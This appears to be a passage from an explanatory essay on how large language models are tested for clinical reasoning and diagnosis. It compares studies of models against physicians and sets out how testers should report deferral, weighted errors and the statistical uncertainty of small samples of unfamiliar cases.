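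The models were also overconfident, choosing −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (ICT&health, 2025) reports that the models tried to explain irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians would ignore. In triage, a harmless detail could therefore change the referral. But some of the lost marks may come from less serious errors. In the asthma item, a model that answers −2 loses 0.4 even though it moves the hypothesis in the right direction, so a tester should report errors of direction separately from errors of size.

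*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to 194 real emergency cases and newer models. The models received the evidence in stages and re-rated up to five competing diagnoses each time. Two physicians had rated the same items, and a third settled their disagreements. The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so it is fairer to expect a model to agree with physicians as well as they agree with each other than to expect perfect agreement. On the final ranking of the diagnoses, the correlation between the two physicians was 0.77. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.63 with the settled ranking.

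Adding the physicians' explanations of the evidence raised GPT-5.2's figure to 0.84. This could mean that the model had the medical knowledge but used it badly, although the explanations may also have revealed which facts mattered. In one case, GPT-5.2 Thinking changed its ratings in the wrong direction but still reached the right diagnosis, so the case would have counted as a complete success if only the final answer had been tested.

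### Results in which models beat physicians

Two other studies, in which models did better than physicians, seem to contradict these findings. Brodeur and colleagues gave 76 randomly chosen cases from a Boston emergency department to o1 and two attending physicians. All three worked from the text of the patients' records at three stages and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from a model, judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

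| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By the time of admission, its lead over the better physician had narrowed to two patients.

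In another experiment, o1-preview scored a median of 89% on five cases about how to manage a patient, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. A group of 25 experts helped develop the marking scheme, so this experiment did measure agreement with expert opinion. But the physicians' scores came from an earlier study. The blogger allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that different people marked the physicians and the model, so some of the gap may come from the marking.

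The second study tested MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for diagnosing patients. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the test used 304 interactive cases, and 21 American and British generalists correctly diagnosed 19.9% of them. But those physicians had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, so the comparison probably exaggerates the system's advantage over doctors in normal practice.

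These are strong results, but the studies measured different things:

| Study | Models | Information | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Ten, including o3 and GPT-4o | A written case and one new fact | Answers of an expert panel |
| Mehandru and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Real cases, with evidence in stages | Agreed ratings of three physicians |
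| Kim and colleagues | Several from around 2024, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | Written questions with a misleading cue | The researchers' answer key |
| Srirag and colleagues | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | A growing conversation with a nurse | The case's assigned urgency level |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | o1 and GPT-4o | Text of real records at three stages | The correct diagnosis |
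| King and Nori | MAI-DxO | Interactive versions of published cases | The correct diagnosis |

A machine that is more accurate than experts must sometimes disagree with them. Suppose experts diagnose 60 of 100 patients correctly and a machine diagnoses 80 correctly. They must disagree about at least 20 patients, because the machine is right about at least 20 whom the experts get wrong. They could disagree about as many as 60, if the machine were right about all 40 of the experts' mistakes and wrong about 20 patients the experts diagnosed correctly. If the purpose is to find the right diagnosis, the machine is better in both cases, but in the second the hospital would need to know which 20 patients the machine got wrong and the experts got right.

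A correct diagnosis also doesn't settle what to do. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency departments often have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, rather than exactly what is wrong. A list of possible diagnoses can contain the right one and still omit a dangerous alternative. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview's list at triage included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than attending physicians or residents included. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which 21 models failed over 80% of the time when asked for a list of possible diagnoses, but less than 40% when asked for the final diagnosis.

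The form of the information probably explains more of the conflict. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested also did better with a completed record than with a conversation. By the time a case is in the record, someone has decided what to ask and which answers to write down. Limiting physicians to the text also prevents them from seeing how ill a patient looks.

A case that is hard for a physician may be familiar to a language model. A generalist may never have seen a rare disease that appears in hundreds of articles in the model's training data. The comparisons with physicians are therefore good evidence that models can help with rare, well-described illnesses, but they provide much less evidence that models can help with the first patients from a chemical leak.

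### What a tester should report

A tester should report results for each degree of unfamiliarity, along with how many cases the machine passed to a person. An invented report might look like this:

| Test patients | Number | Passed to a person | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital and years as the training data | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 57 of 1,900 (3%) |
| Another hospital | 500 | 50 (10%) | 27 of 450 (6%) |
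| A drug hides one of the usual signs | 100 | 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| An illness missing from the training data | 20 | 2 (10%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| All | 2,620 | 172 (7%) | 109 of 2,448 (4%) |

Although the overall error rate was only 4%, the machine was wrong in half the cases it decided for patients with the illness missing from its training data. It also passed on a smaller share of patients with this illness than of patients whose drugs hid a sign, so its choice of cases to pass on didn't reflect how unreliable its answers were.

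Error rates are comparable only when machines defer the same share of cases to a person, because a machine can reduce its errors by deciding fewer cases. The tester also needs to know whether the machine defers the right cases. Suppose a machine would make 20 errors if it decided all of 100 unfamiliar cases, and it defers 30. If it chose those 30 at random, it would make about 14 errors on the other 70. If it makes only 10, its choice is better than chance. The report should then add the person's errors on the 30 to the machine's, since a hospital, for example, cares about the result for all 100 patients.

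The tester should also report missed emergencies separately from needless referrals, and give a total that weights each type of error by how serious the hospital considers it. Otherwise, small errors can hide serious ones. Jiang and colleagues describe a test with 184 marking criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety.

Unfamiliar cases are usually scarce, so the results for them are uncertain. For the missing illness in the table, 9 errors in 18 cases is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 26% to 74%. Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. If the true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in 100 cases is

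(1 − *e*)^100.

A machine with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 unfamiliar cases. By the usual 95% standard, a tester who sees no errors in 100 such cases can therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%. A machine with a true error rate of 1% would get a perfect score 37% of the time. For larger tests, the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves possible is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

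Several versions of one case don't count as several independent cases. The 64 emergency answers in the main ChatGPT Health test, for example, came from only four descriptions. If a tester makes ten versions of each of ten cases, and the machine treats all versions of a case alike, a perfect score on the 100 versions counts as only ten independent successes. The true error rate could then be as high as 26%.

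Writing more cases would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but the result would still apply only to the kinds of case the writers imagined. A hospital that sees ten patients a year with a particular unusual problem would need 300 years to collect 3,000 real cases.
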